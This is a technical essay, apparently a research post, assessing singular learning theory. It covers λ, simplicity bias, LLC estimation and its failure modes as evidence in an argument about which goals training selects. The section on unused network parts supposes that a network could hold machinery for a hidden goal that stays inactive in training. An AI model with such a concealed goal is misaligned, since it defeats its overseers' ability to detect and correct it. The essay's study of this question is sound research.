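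The theorem requires the power r to exceed 9(D(D−1))^(L−1), where L is the number of layers of weights and D is the largest width after the input. Even with two layers of weights and a width of three, r has to exceed 54, which is far above the powers used in practice. The step from critical points to a low λ is also informal, because it treats λ as half the number of directions in which the function can move, which is correct only if the loss is exactly quadratic. For Graziani's network with r = 3, this formula gives λ = 0 at the most degenerate weights, where the actual value is 1/6.

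Graziani used the theorem to show that λ cannot distinguish between many of the functions these networks compute. If smaller versions of the network can neither compute a function nor approach it in the limit, its λ is d/2 with m = 1, where d is now the number of weights minus the number of independent ways to rescale them without changing the function. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has six weights and two rescalings, so λ = 2 for all such functions (a power of 3 is enough for this small network). λ is the same even though one of these functions might have short, round coefficients and another might need thousands of digits.

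In this family, λ behaves like a measure of how much of the network a function needs. That may well correlate with program length across very different functions, but two goals that need the same number of neurons would have the same λ.

### The simplicity bias of the parameter-function map

Skalse prefers an older explanation of generalisation that does not use λ. *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (Louis, 2025) divides this explanation into two hypotheses. The first is that the parameter-function map is exponentially biased towards simple functions, so random weights are far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. The second is that this bias is the main source of a trained network's inductive bias, and that the optimiser has only a secondary effect. If both hold, training usually finds a simple function that fits the data, and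 Skalse argues that singular learning theory is no longer needed.

Part of the first hypothesis follows from a short argument about codes. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights compute the function f. One way to describe f is to describe the map and the prior, then use a code that gives each function a name of about −log₂ P(f) bits. The shortest description of f can't be much longer than this one, so

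P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

where c covers the description of the map and the prior, and doesn't depend on f. Complex functions must therefore be improbable under any map that is itself simple.

The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a simple function can be improbable too. Louis notes that even a uniform distribution over functions satisfies it. A commenter on Skalse's essay used this to argue that Skalse's objection to singular learning theory also applies to the inequality. Fitting polynomials also has a simple parameter-function map, and it often generalises badly. The inequality, like singular learning theory, leaves open why neural networks give high probability to so many useful simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) lists conditions under which a map may show the bias, such as being simple and nonlinear.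 The last condition excludes maps that act like pseudorandom number generators, and the paper calls it perhaps the least understood.

The better support is experimental, and includes Mingard and colleagues' paper on random weights, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). There are also a few exact results, including one Louis describes for a perceptron, a single unit that sorts inputs into two classes. With random weights and no bias term, the number of inputs the perceptron puts in a given class is equally likely to take any of its possible values. Far fewer functions put nearly all inputs in one class than divide them evenly, so each of these lopsided functions is more probable. The lopsided functions are also simpler.

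In deep networks with tanh units, the bias towards simple functions fades once the variance of the random weights passes a threshold, in what physicists call the chaotic regime. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* showed that moving towards this regime also harms generalisation. This is good evidence for Skalse's complaint about the prior. Normal distributions with small and large variances are both positive everywhere, so λ at any given weights is the same under both, yet the small-variance prior strongly favours simple functions and the large-variance prior hardly does. Their free energies differ only in the term that doesn't grow with n.

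Evidence for the second hypothesis is mixed. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and found that the resulting networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues used more data and estimated volumes with methods from molecular dynamics. They mostly found that typical solutions generalised about as well as trained ones or better. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* tested whether the amount of data could explain the difference. It used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, and estimated how many of the weight settings that fit all the training images reach each level of test accuracy.

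For the smallest network on the MNIST handwritten digits, a typical perfect fit to 30 images classified 28.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 58.7% after gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Across three architectures and two datasets, the advantage of gradient descent fell from 21–30 percentage points to 5–14 as the training set grew, though not at every step. So the map seems to account for more of the result as data accumulate, but the optimiser still made a clear difference at 600 images. The networks also had two-valued weights, which makes them quite different from ordinary networks.

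None of this shows that program length is the right way to measure the complexity of goals. Skalse acknowledges that the experiments show a bias toward simple functions under many complexity measures but don't identify which measure networks follow. For fully connected networks, he expects it to be close to the size of the smallest Boolean circuit that computes the function, and circuit size can rank two functions differently than program length does.

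## Networks away from a minimum and models that cannot match the data

Every calculation of λ so far has started from weights with the lowest loss in their neighbourhood. Trained networks are rarely at such a point. Developers often stop training while the loss is still falling, and the random batches in SGD keep the weights moving. Weight decay also pulls the weights towards zero, so training settles where the slope of the loss balances this pull rather than where the slope is zero.

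### Why the definition needs a minimum

Suppose a model has one weight between −1 and 1, and its excess loss relative to w* = 0 is D(w) = w. Every weight below 0 then has lower loss than w*. The condition D ≤ ε holds from −1 to ε, a length of 1 + ε, which approaches 1 rather than 0 as ε shrinks, so the exponent λ would be 0. A saddle such as D = w₁² − w₂² has the same problem, because the area with D ≤ ε approaches half of the square in which both weights lie between −1 and 1. Any point with lower-loss weights right next to it would get λ = 0, the lowest possible complexity, whatever the network computes there.

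### A distribution tied to the current weights

Lau and colleagues replace the ball around w* with a quadratic penalty. They sample weights with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from the current weights. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and γ sets how tightly the penalty holds the samples near w*. The estimated LLC is

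nβ × (average of L_n(w) over the sampled weights − L_n(w*))

At a true minimum, the volume law implies that this estimate is approximately λ. Watanabe proved that with β = 1/log n, its expected value approaches λ as n grows, provided that the samples stay in a small enough closed region. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the quadratic penalty gives the same value for suitable γ.

Away from a minimum, there is no λ for the estimate to approach, but the distribution that the estimator samples from still exists. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) calls this distribution the "local Bayesian model" of a training checkpoint and uses it to study the network. The estimated LLC is best read as a property of this local model, which depends on the choice of n, β and γ. It measures how much higher the loss is, on average, at the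 sampled weights than at the current ones.

### The sampler

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which works as follows.

1. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a random batch of data and compute the gradient g of its average loss.
3. Change w by −(η/2)(nβg + γ(w − w*)), where η is the step size, and add normal noise with variance η to every weight.
4. Record the batch's loss and go back to step 2, usually thousands of times.
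5. Discard the early losses, average the rest, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

This is gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards w*. The noise keeps the weights wandering, and the share of time they spend in a region should match the region's probability. No theorem guarantees this for neural networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that the existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, and that even simple networks with two layers of weights exceed it.

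The step size matters most in practice. The estimate is too low if the step size is too small for the sampler to spread out before the run ends, while too large a step size causes numerical errors that raise the estimate or make the run diverge. Lau and colleagues recommend running the sampler until the recorded loss stops rising, and tuning η with a standard diagnostic for numerical error.

### What the settings count

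Even a perfect sampler gives different answers for different β and γ. Along a direction in which the loss is quadratic with second derivative h, the sampled weights have variance 1/(nβh + γ), so the direction adds

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to the correct value of ½ only if h is well above γ/(nβ). A direction in which the loss is a straight slope s subtracts (nβs)²/γ, because the samples drift downhill.

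The table compares two sets of settings. The first is β = 1/log n with a million samples and γ = 1, as in tests on networks whose λ is known. The second is the set that *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used for the Pythia language models.

| Loss along one direction | Correct contribution to λ | Estimate with nβ = 72,400, γ = 1 | Estimate with nβ = 30, γ = 300 |
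|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 0.001w² | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001w | undefined | −52 | about 0 |

The first choice is accurate at a minimum but very sensitive to slopes. A slope of 0.0001 nats per unit of weight cancels the contribution of about a hundred ordinary directions. The second choice is barely affected by the slope but counts only directions with a curvature well above 10. This may partly explain why the estimates for Pythia were only in the hundreds. The runs were also short, at 100 or 200 steps, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 in the tests on networks with known λ. Urdshals and colleagues write that they don't fully understand how β affects the estimates.

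The second choice depends on curvature, so it also brings back the problem of rescaling. The excess loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has an LLC of 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 1/10), but with nβ = 30 and γ = 300 the estimates are about 0.14 and 0.48, respectively.

A short sampling run has a similar effect to a strong penalty. If T is the step size times the number of steps, a quadratic direction with curvature h adds about ½(1 − exp(−nβhT)) to the estimate, ignoring the penalty. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy. In the learning-rate experiments, T was 0.0006 and nβ was about 4,600, so a direction with curvature 1 added 0.47 and one with curvature 0.01 added 0.014. The lower estimates could therefore reflect gentler curvature instead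 of a lower λ.

Estimates are negative when the samples have a lower average loss than w*, either because w* is on a slope or a saddle, or because the sampler moves from a minimum to a region of lower loss. Smaller steps, shorter runs and a larger γ all help, but they also make the estimate less sensitive to the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues removed the negative and divergent runs from the ResNet18 results by hand, and report that there were too few to change the curves. Slopes can also lower an estimate without making it negative, which is harder to notice. An estimate of 200 could be 250 from curved directions minus 50 from slopes.

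### Checks against known values

The main test uses deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in sequence, with no nonlinear step between them. These networks compute only linear functions, but their minima are degenerate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their λ. Lau and colleagues generated between 54 and 100 random networks in each of six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million weights. The estimates followed the formula closely across this range, including at weights found by SGD.

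Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the formula used in this test gives the lowest LLC of any of the best weights. Lau and colleagues picked best weights at random, so the true LLC at those weights could be higher than the formula's value. For example, suppose two 2×2 matrices should multiply to zero. The formula gives λ = 3/2, which is the LLC when both matrices are zero. When one is zero and the other is the identity, the loss rises quadratically in all four weights of the zero matrix, so the LLC is 2.

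Hitchcock and Hoogland generated weights whose exact LLC they could compute, and compared five samplers. In networks of up to about 10,000 weights, SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical best weights but too low at the most degenerate ones. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight gave estimates that were too high at the typical ones. In larger networks, the exact LLC was computable only at the most degenerate weights, and there the adaptive variants did best overall. They also ordered pairs of networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers did, including step sizes too small to give accurate values.

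Deep linear networks are an incomplete test, because their LLC is always half the number of directions that lead away from the set of best weights. That count is wrong for degeneracies like that of w₁²w₂⁴, which deep linear networks don't have.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, offers a check for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Suppose a network has one input, one output and no biases, and the correct output is always 0. To find the bound at the setting where all weights are zero, one adds up the powers of x that appear in the activation function's power series, starting with the smallest. The total can be at most the number of input weights, and the number of powers used can be at most the number of output weights. If only part of the last power fits within the total, it counts as that fraction of a power. The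 number of powers counted is an upper bound on 2λ.

The power series of the swish function, x/(1 + e^(−x)), contains the powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. With three hidden units, the powers counted in the bound can add up to at most 3, so only 1 and 2 are counted. This makes λ at most 1, while d/2 is 3. For networks with one input, the bound equals the exact value in the cases already solved, so it can reveal both overestimates and underestimates of the LLC. With more inputs, the bound can be higher than the true LLC, and then it can reveal only overestimates. The bound also assumes that the data are realizable.

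### Data that no weights can match

Real data are probably never exactly realizable. Watanabe's theory still applies if two conditions that realizability guarantees continue to hold. The best weights must all give the same predictions (essential uniqueness), and the mean of r² must be at most a constant times D(w) (relatively finite variance). Here r is the log probability that the best weights assign to a sample minus the log probability that w assigns to it.

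This limits the noise. Over n samples, the total difference in loss between w and the best weights averages nD(w), with a standard deviation of at most a constant times √(nD(w)). For weights with D(w) near 1/n, the average and the standard deviation are both of order 1, so chance can't move the posterior far from the best weights.

A singular model can meet both conditions without matching the data. Suppose the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and the model is normal with mean w₁w₂ and variance 1, with both weights between −1 and 1. No weights give the right variance. The best weights have w₁w₂ = 0, and they all make the same prediction. The excess loss is (w₁w₂)²/2, and the mean of r² is at most 8.5 times the excess loss, so the theory applies, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

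Suppose the data are points in the plane, normally distributed around the origin with variance 1 in each direction, and the model is the same distribution centred somewhere on a circle of radius 1. Its only weight is the angle. All angles have the same average loss but give different predictions, so uniqueness fails. D is 0 everywhere, so λ = 0. But the sample mean lies slightly to one side of the origin, and the posterior concentrates on the angle closest to it. With a million samples, the best angle for the sample fits it about 1,250 nats better, on average, than an angle chosen in advance. This advantage grows as √n, faster than any multiple of log n.

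Making the best angle unique isn't enough. If the radius is 1 + w⁴ instead of 1, where w is the angle, the best angle is 0 and D is about w⁴, so λ = 1/4. But the predictions change in proportion to w, so the mean of r² is about w², which is far larger than D near 0. With a million samples, λ log n is about 3.5 nats, but if the sample mean is one standard error off to the side, moving the angle toward it can improve the fit by about 47 nats.

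Watanabe's *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory* (2010) states a closely related condition, that the excess loss is at least a constant times the divergence between the best predictions and those of w. This condition always holds if the data are realizable or the model is regular, but it can fail if neither is true. When it holds, the free energy formula keeps its form. As *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) describes, the only change is to measure excess loss from the best available weights instead of from the true distribution, so the error of those weights becomes part of nL_n(w*). Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the variance condition is for real data.

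Premise 1 of the argument about goals can mean that two goals lead to the same predictions on the training distribution, or only that they have the same average loss. In the second case, chance differences between their total losses on the sample are of order √n. With a million samples, these differences are on the order of a thousand nats, while a difference of 10 in λ amounts to 138 nats.

### Measuring the volume directly

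One can also estimate the volume at a fixed tolerance instead of taking a limit. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the probability that weights drawn from a normal or uniform prior land in a region around the trained network where the behaviour is similar. If similarity is measured against the trained network's own behaviour, w* doesn't have to be a minimum of the loss and the data don't have to be realizable, because the difference from that behaviour is zero at w* and never negative.

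The method measures how far one can move from w* in different directions before leaving the region. In d dimensions, each direction contributes to the volume in proportion to that distance raised to the power d. With 1,000 weights, a direction that is 1% longer contributes about 21,000 times as much. Directions chosen uniformly would almost always miss the few that account for most of the volume, so the method favours directions that are likely to be long. If it still misses the longest ones, the estimate will be too low.

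The estimated volume fell during training, and it was smaller for networks that overfit and for poisoned networks, which generalised badly. Scherlis and Belrose conclude only that their estimate correlates with the true local volume. They suggest using SGLD to find better directions, which would be slower but could be used to check the faster method.

Unlike λ, the measured volume reflects curvature and the prior, which the free energy formula puts into its constant. The volume also depends on the tolerance, and comparing volumes at two tolerances gives an exponent for the range between them. For the excess loss w₁²w₂², the exact volumes at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ give an exponent of 0.43, while λ is 0.5. When two goals are compared at a realistic sample size n, the volume at a tolerance of about 1/n approximates what the posterior depends on better than λ does.

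### Rankings, ratios and absolute values

Rankings have the best support, especially between checkpoints of one network with the same data and sampler settings, as in the Pythia experiment. But coarse settings can reverse a ranking. Suppose solution A has ten directions with loss w⁴ and solution B has three with loss w². Their LLCs are 2.5 and 1.5, but with nβ = 30 and γ = 300 the estimates are about 0.01 and 0.25. A ranking is more convincing if it stays the same when β, γ and the run length change.

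Ratios are meaningful only if the settings reduce every contribution by the same factor. In the table above, the ratio between the contributions of w² and w⁴ should be 2, but with the second choice of settings it is about 80. Absolute values are reasonable for deep linear networks, where researchers can check them, but not for large language models.

None of these comparisons is precise enough for the argument about goals, because Carlsmith's 50 bits correspond to a difference of only about 2.5 in λ at a million samples. According to Lau and colleagues' expansion, the estimate of λ has a random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)) even with perfect sampling, which is about 4 for λ = 500 and a million samples.

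## Whether real training follows the free energy

Premise 2 of the argument from simplicity is about training, but the free energy formula describes Bayesian updating with a fixed number of weights as n goes to infinity. To support the premise with this formula, one has to show that it describes the posterior of a large network at a realistic n, and that gradient descent tends to end where the posterior is concentrated.

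### Small mismatches

Dmitry Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, disputes that the formula applies at realistic n. He accepts that for any fixed network it becomes accurate once n is large enough. But he points out that the theory depends on exact degeneracy, and almost any small change to a degenerate loss function makes that function regular. Real networks have many sources of small mismatch, such as approximating a smooth curve with a limited number of units.

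Adding two small terms to the excess loss w₁²w₂² shows the effect:

D = (w₁w₂)² + δw₁² + δw₂²

When δ = 0, λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For any positive δ, only the centre of the cross has zero excess loss, and the loss around it is a quadratic bowl, so λ = 1. The table compares δ = 0 with δ = 10⁻⁴, again for weights between −1 and 1. The last column gives the exponent with which the volume shrinks from one row to the next.

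| Tolerance ε | Share of the square with δ = 0 | Share with δ = 10⁻⁴ | Exponent with δ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 33% | 33% | |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.6% | 5.0% | 0.41 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.79% | 0.27% | 0.63 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.10% | 0.0071% | 0.79 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.013% | 0.000078% | 0.98 |

The small terms add at most δ to the loss along the arms of the cross, so they hardly matter while ε is well above δ. When ε falls below δ, the arms shorten to a length of √(ε/δ). When ε falls below about δ², the arms are no longer than the centre is wide, and the remaining region is close to a disc. Since n samples correspond to a tolerance of about 1/n, a Bayesian learner would treat this model as singular with fewer than 10,000 samples and as regular with far more than 100 million.

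Degeneracy that comes from the architecture can remain despite a mismatch. The model with output w₁w₂²x has λ = 1/2 rather than d/2 = 1 when the correct output is 0.001x instead of 0, because increasing one weight and reducing the other can still leave the function unchanged. Vaintrob grants that such symmetries lower λ, but considers their effect small compared with the degeneracy that researchers measure in networks.

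### A product of two matrices

One of Vaintrob's examples has the same problem in many dimensions. The model is a product of two trainable matrices, fitted to a target matrix M. The singular values of M, which are unrelated to singular models, are the factors by which M stretches space in perpendicular directions. If some of them are exactly zero, λ is lower. For two 2×2 matrices, λ is 3/2 when both singular values are zero and 2 when neither is.

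In the weight matrices of trained networks, most singular values roughly follow a power law. The i-th largest is about i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so many are small but none is zero. To apply the theory, one would have to treat all the values after some cutoff as zero. That approximation works only if n samples are enough to detect the smallest value kept but too few to detect the largest value dropped.

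Detecting a singular value s takes roughly 1/s² samples, up to a constant factor. With α = 0.4, this gives 39.8 for the 100th value and 40.1 for the 101st, which are too close for a suitable n to lie between them. In a matrix with 1,000 singular values, dropping the last 900 also removes about 47% of the sum of the squares.

Vaintrob reports that the simplified model fails at every n and doesn't even predict the right power law for the free energy, though he leaves out most of the calculation. He mentions two possible replies, that the singular values outside the power law may be the important ones and that factoring a matrix may be a poor model of learning in general. But the lack of a clear cutoff follows from the power law alone.

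### Modular addition

Vaintrob's other example is a network that learns to add numbers modulo a prime. He relies on a calculation from mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the interactions among many parts with their average effect. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) carried out such a calculation in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, for a network whose hidden units square their inputs. They assumed training by Langevin dynamics, the noisy gradient descent that SGLD approximates. Langevin dynamics samples from the Bayesian posterior for a normal prior if it includes weight decay and runs for long enough.

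In the limit of a very wide hidden layer with suitably small output weights, the posterior splits into independent, identical distributions, one for each hidden neuron. With little data, every neuron's weights fluctuate around a state that does not depend on the task. With more data, some neurons specialise in the task while the rest remain in that state, much as droplets form in a vapour. With enough data, all the neurons specialise.

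Vaintrob argues that, to leading order, the free energy is then the number of neurons times a fixed amount per neuron. This amount is an integral over the distribution of a neuron's weights, and no single setting of those weights dominates it. He adds that, unlike λ, it need not be a rational number. That difference alone proves little, because an exponent measured at a finite tolerance needn't equal λ either. More importantly, finding the most degenerate weights and calculating their λ would not give the free energy. In an idealised version of the calculation, the mean-field result holds until n is exponential in the number of neurons.

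*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes something similar in trained two-layer networks. These networks represent numbers as waves and compute the answer by a majority vote among neurons, so the result depends on all the neurons together.

### A network that learns zero

Even when the degeneracy is exact, the formula can require a very large amount of data before it becomes accurate. According to Vaintrob, the amount needed to guarantee its accuracy is, in the worst case, exponential in some power of the number of weights. His later essay *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* considers a network with one input, 128 tanh units and 256 weights, whose correct output is always 0.

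In the essay, the network's output is a sum of modes, which are polynomials of increasing degree that are uncorrelated over the input distribution. With input weights between −1 and 1, the squared size of the degree-k mode falls roughly as e^(−π√k), so a learner can't detect that mode until n is about e^(π√k). Each detectable mode adds at most 1/2 to the measured exponent, so the exponent can stay far below λ until n is very large. In Vaintrob's sampling experiment, the exponent grew roughly as the square of log n.

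*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* gave λ as 64. A commenter and, by email, Watanabe pointed out that the true value is much lower, and Vaintrob agreed. Kurumadani's upper bound for such networks gives about 5.7. The lower value weakens the example considerably. Only odd degrees occur, so an exponent of 64 would require 128 detectable modes and about 10²² samples, ignoring constant factors. An exponent of 5.7 requires only 11 or 12 modes, which could be detectable with a few million samples.

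Vaintrob replied that the basic problem remains, and for wide networks his objection is reasonable. With 10,000 tanh units, the bound on λ is about 50. If λ is close to that, the network needs 100 detectable modes and about 10¹⁹ samples. But this depends on λ growing with the width, and the commenter noted that in a two-layer linear network, λ is the same at every width.

### The exponent at a chosen scale

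Much of the theory still holds if one replaces the limit with the exponent at a tolerance of about 1/n. The term λ log n in the free energy then becomes a sum of exponents over the scales down to 1/n. In the table above, lowering the tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ adds (0.41 + 0.63 + 0.79) × log 100, or about 8.4 nats, to this term. Using λ = 1 throughout would add 13.8 nats.

*A correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) treats sample size as the inverse of temperature and defines a "learning capacity" that corresponds to heat capacity. Vaintrob interprets the estimated LLC as this kind of quantity. He considers the estimates useful and expects low-loss regions to be larger for networks that generalise well, but he objects to calling the result a learning coefficient because the name implies that it comes from a singularity. Bushnaq's bound avoids this problem because it uses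 the volume at a chosen tolerance.

Murfet responds to doubts about the limit by arguing that only experiments can show when an asymptotic formula is accurate, as with similar approximations throughout physics. The formula predicted the switch from pentagon to hexagon, but the network had only 18 weights, and Vaintrob already accepts the theory for models with around 20 weights and for some highly symmetric tasks. Murfet calls it an open question whether the formula remains useful for larger models.

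Murfet also objects to calling singular learning theory a theory of infinite data. He is right that much of it deals with the difference between the loss on a finite sample and the average loss, but this doesn't show that λ log n is the largest difference between two regions at a given n. One critic guessed that networks with more weights than data usually learn to generalise while the supposedly minor terms are still larger than λ log n. If so, the constant term would decide between two goals that fit equally well.

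### A loss with kinks

The theorem also assumes that the loss is analytic, which generally isn't true of networks with ReLU units. Skalse gives an example with two weights and the loss

min(|w₁|, |w₂|)

The weights with zero loss again form a cross. With an analytic loss such as w₁²w₂², the posterior slowly concentrates around the centre as n grows. About 18% of the weights with excess loss below 10⁻⁴ lie in the small square where neither weight exceeds 0.1 in size, and the share rises to 55% at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. With Skalse's loss, the share is about 10% at every small tolerance, because the arms have the same width all the way to the centre, so the crossing point gets no extra probability despite its special geometry.

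Skalse doesn't regard ReLU units as a serious problem by themselves, since analytic functions can approximate them closely. The problem arises when this approximation is combined with the limit of infinite data. An analytic version of his loss is flatter near the centre, and this flatness eventually dominates as the data grows, even if the original loss has none. As with the small terms in δ, two almost identical losses can have different limits.

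### Gradient descent and the posterior

Even a perfect formula for the posterior would describe training only if training roughly sampled from it. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an early popular account of the theory, acknowledged this problem. Physicists often replace an average over time with an average over all possible states, which works if the system visits states in proportion to their probability, but SGD doesn't do this in general.

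The difference can be large in the model with output w₁w₂x. If the correct output is always 0, gradient descent with very small steps leaves w₁² − w₂² unchanged. Starting from (0.8, 0.3), it ends at about (0.74, 0) however much data there is. If we choose starting points uniformly from the square, only 3.5% of runs end with both weights below 0.1 in size, although this region contains 55% of the volume at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. Using random batches doesn't move the weights toward this region after the model fits every example exactly, because every batch then has a gradient of zero and SGD stops.

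Added noise, as in Langevin dynamics, would let the weights move along the cross, but Scherlis and Belrose note that in real networks this would take unrealistically long to reach the right distribution. They think ordinary training probably doesn't sample from the posterior. They also point out that SGD departs from the posterior on small scales, which is awkward for λ because it describes the limit of small tolerances.

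A weaker claim is that gradient descent and random sampling find solutions that generalise about equally well. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, in a simple setting, that this depends on the network's shape. When a network is very wide compared with its depth, most solutions that fit the training data, measured by volume, generalise poorly, so gradient descent is necessary. When it is very deep compared with its width, most generalise well. Experiments such as those in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* also give mixed results.

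These results concern test accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about λ. Two solutions can have the same accuracy but different learning coefficients. Gradient descent could match random sampling on accuracy and still reach such solutions with quite different probabilities.

Skalse, a critic of the theory, considers this gap minor because gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling in experiments. Murfet, a proponent, thought the gap was probably larger than Skalse did. Murfet has since said he expects the posterior probabilities of regions to explain much of where SGD goes, but that the work to show this remains to be done. Hoogland told Filan in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* that much of his group's research tests whether Bayesian predictions hold for SGD.

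Other theorists start from the training process. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) identify five growing bodies of work that point towards a general theory, and describe them as broadly concerned with the dynamics of training.

### Claims that training prefers a lower λ

With finite data, a region with a lower λ can be the less probable one, even for a perfect Bayesian learner. Suppose goals A and B fit the data equally well. Around A, the excess loss is the near-singular one with δ = 10⁻⁴, so λ = 1. Around B, it is w₁² + w₂⁴, so λ = 3/4. B has the lower λ, but with n = 10,000 samples, the volume at a tolerance of 1/n is about 57 times as large around A. The volume around B is larger only once n exceeds about 6.5 × 10¹⁵. At any realistic n, the volumes at that tolerance are a better guide than λ to which goal is more probable.

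Even if the volume is measured at the right scale, gradient descent needn't favour the solution with lower free energy. Under the posterior, more data shifts the odds between two equally good solutions because it shrinks the region around one faster than the region around the other. But a network that has already reached one solution has no gradient pushing it towards the other, and more data that both fit won't create one. Which goal it learns then depends on where training starts and which solution it reaches first. A lower λ might make a solution easier to reach, but this doesn't follow from the free energy formula.

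## What unused, duplicated and error-corrected parts cost

A trained network can contain parts that don't affect its outputs in training, such as neurons that never fire, second copies of a working part, or machinery that only matters on unfamiliar inputs. If a network had a hidden goal that made no difference in training, some of the machinery for that goal could be among these parts. How much such a part adds to λ depends on how the training loss responds to small changes in its weights, and only loosely on how many weights it has.

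### Idle and duplicated weights

Suppose the correct output for each input x is x itself, and the training inputs are spread between −1 and 1. The model wx has λ = 1/2. The table shows what happens when we add a spare part to it.

| Model | State of the spare part | λ at that solution |
|---|---|---|
| wx | none | 1/2 |
| wx + u·max(0, x − 2) | never active in training | 1/2 |
| (a + b)x | second copy of the weight | 1/2 |
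| wx + u·tanh(vx) | idle because v = 0 | 2/3 |
| wx + u·tanh(vx) | idle because u = 0, while v is not 0 | 1 |

The ReLU unit max(0, x − 2) outputs zero for every training input, so u can take any value and adds nothing to λ. But u still affects the model's behaviour on inputs outside the training set. For example, at x = 3 the model outputs 3 + u.

The second copy of the weight doesn't change the log n term of the free energy, because only the sum a + b has to be right. It does slightly raise the constant term. If every weight has a uniform prior between −2 and 2, the volume near the solutions is three quarters of what it is for the single weight w, which adds 0.29 nats to the free energy at every n.

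The tanh neuron contributes nothing at either of its two solutions, but small changes to its weights can make it contribute. Near v = 0, the series for tanh gives

wx + u·tanh(vx) = (w + uv)x − uv³x³/3 + …

Near v = 0, a change in w can cancel the neuron's first-order effect. With s = w + uv − 1, the excess loss behaves like s² + u²v⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. At u = 0 and v = 1, for example, a small change in u adds u·tanh(x) to the output. No change in w can cancel this, since tanh(x) is not proportional to x, so the loss rises quadratically in two directions and λ = 1. With a million samples, the idle neuron therefore adds about 2.3 nats to the free energy in the first case and 6.9 in the second.

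The same reasoning applies to a spare tanh neuron beside a tanh neuron that the task needs. Kurumadani's upper bound on λ, which is exact for one input and one output, rises by 1/2 when the spare neuron's weights are all zero. It rises by only 1/4 when the spare neuron duplicates the needed neuron's input weight, because the needed neuron can then compensate for more of the spare one's small errors. The bound grows slowly with width, so a hundred spare neurons add at most 5 to λ.

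### A machine that misreads its program

Some spare parts correct errors. Murfet's essay *Simple versus Short* argues that λ can favour such parts even when they make a program longer. Its example is a universal Turing machine, which reads a program from a description tape and runs it on an input. Each time the machine reads a symbol of the program, it has a small probability of reading a different one. These error probabilities are continuous parameters, like the weights of a network, and an ordinary program is the point where they are all zero. A learner can then apply Bayesian updating to the parameters, using examples of inputs and correct outputs.

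The model comes from *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021). In their version, the machine draws a new sample every time it reads a symbol, so reading the same symbol three times gives three independent chances to get it right.

Murfet calls a program robust to s errors at some position, on a given input, if the output stays correct whenever at most s of the readings at that position go wrong. It must not matter which readings these are. Let ε be the probability of misreading the symbol at that position, and let the loss be the squared probability of a wrong output. The essay's lemma states that if the program is robust to s errors, the loss has no terms in ε up to the power s + 1. Suppose that only this symbol can be misread, and only as one other symbol. The loss then grows at most as fast as ε^(s+2) near zero, which gives

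λ ≤ 1/(s + 2)

Every program is robust to zero errors, so each symbol adds at most 1/2 to the program's complexity. If misreading a symbol once is harmless, that symbol adds at most 1/3.

A wrong output requires at least s + 1 misreadings, so its probability is of order ε^(s+1) or smaller. Squaring this probability gives order ε^(2(s+1)) or smaller, which tightens the upper bound on λ to 1/(2(s + 1)), or 1/4 for s = 1.

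### Reading again and storing again

In each of the three small cases below, the output depends on a single bit of the program, and any vote works perfectly.

1. The machine reads the bit once. The output is wrong with probability ε, the loss is ε², and λ = 1/2.
2. The machine reads the same bit three times and takes a majority vote. At least two readings have to fail, which has probability 3ε² − 2ε³. The loss is about 9ε⁴, so λ = 1/4.
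3. The program stores three copies of the bit, with separate error probabilities ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, and the machine reads each copy once before voting. The output is wrong with a probability of about ε₁ε₂ + ε₁ε₃ + ε₂ε₃. To keep this below a small number δ, the three error probabilities typically have to be around √δ or less, so the volume is proportional to δ^(3/2). The loss is the square of the probability, which gives λ = 3/4.

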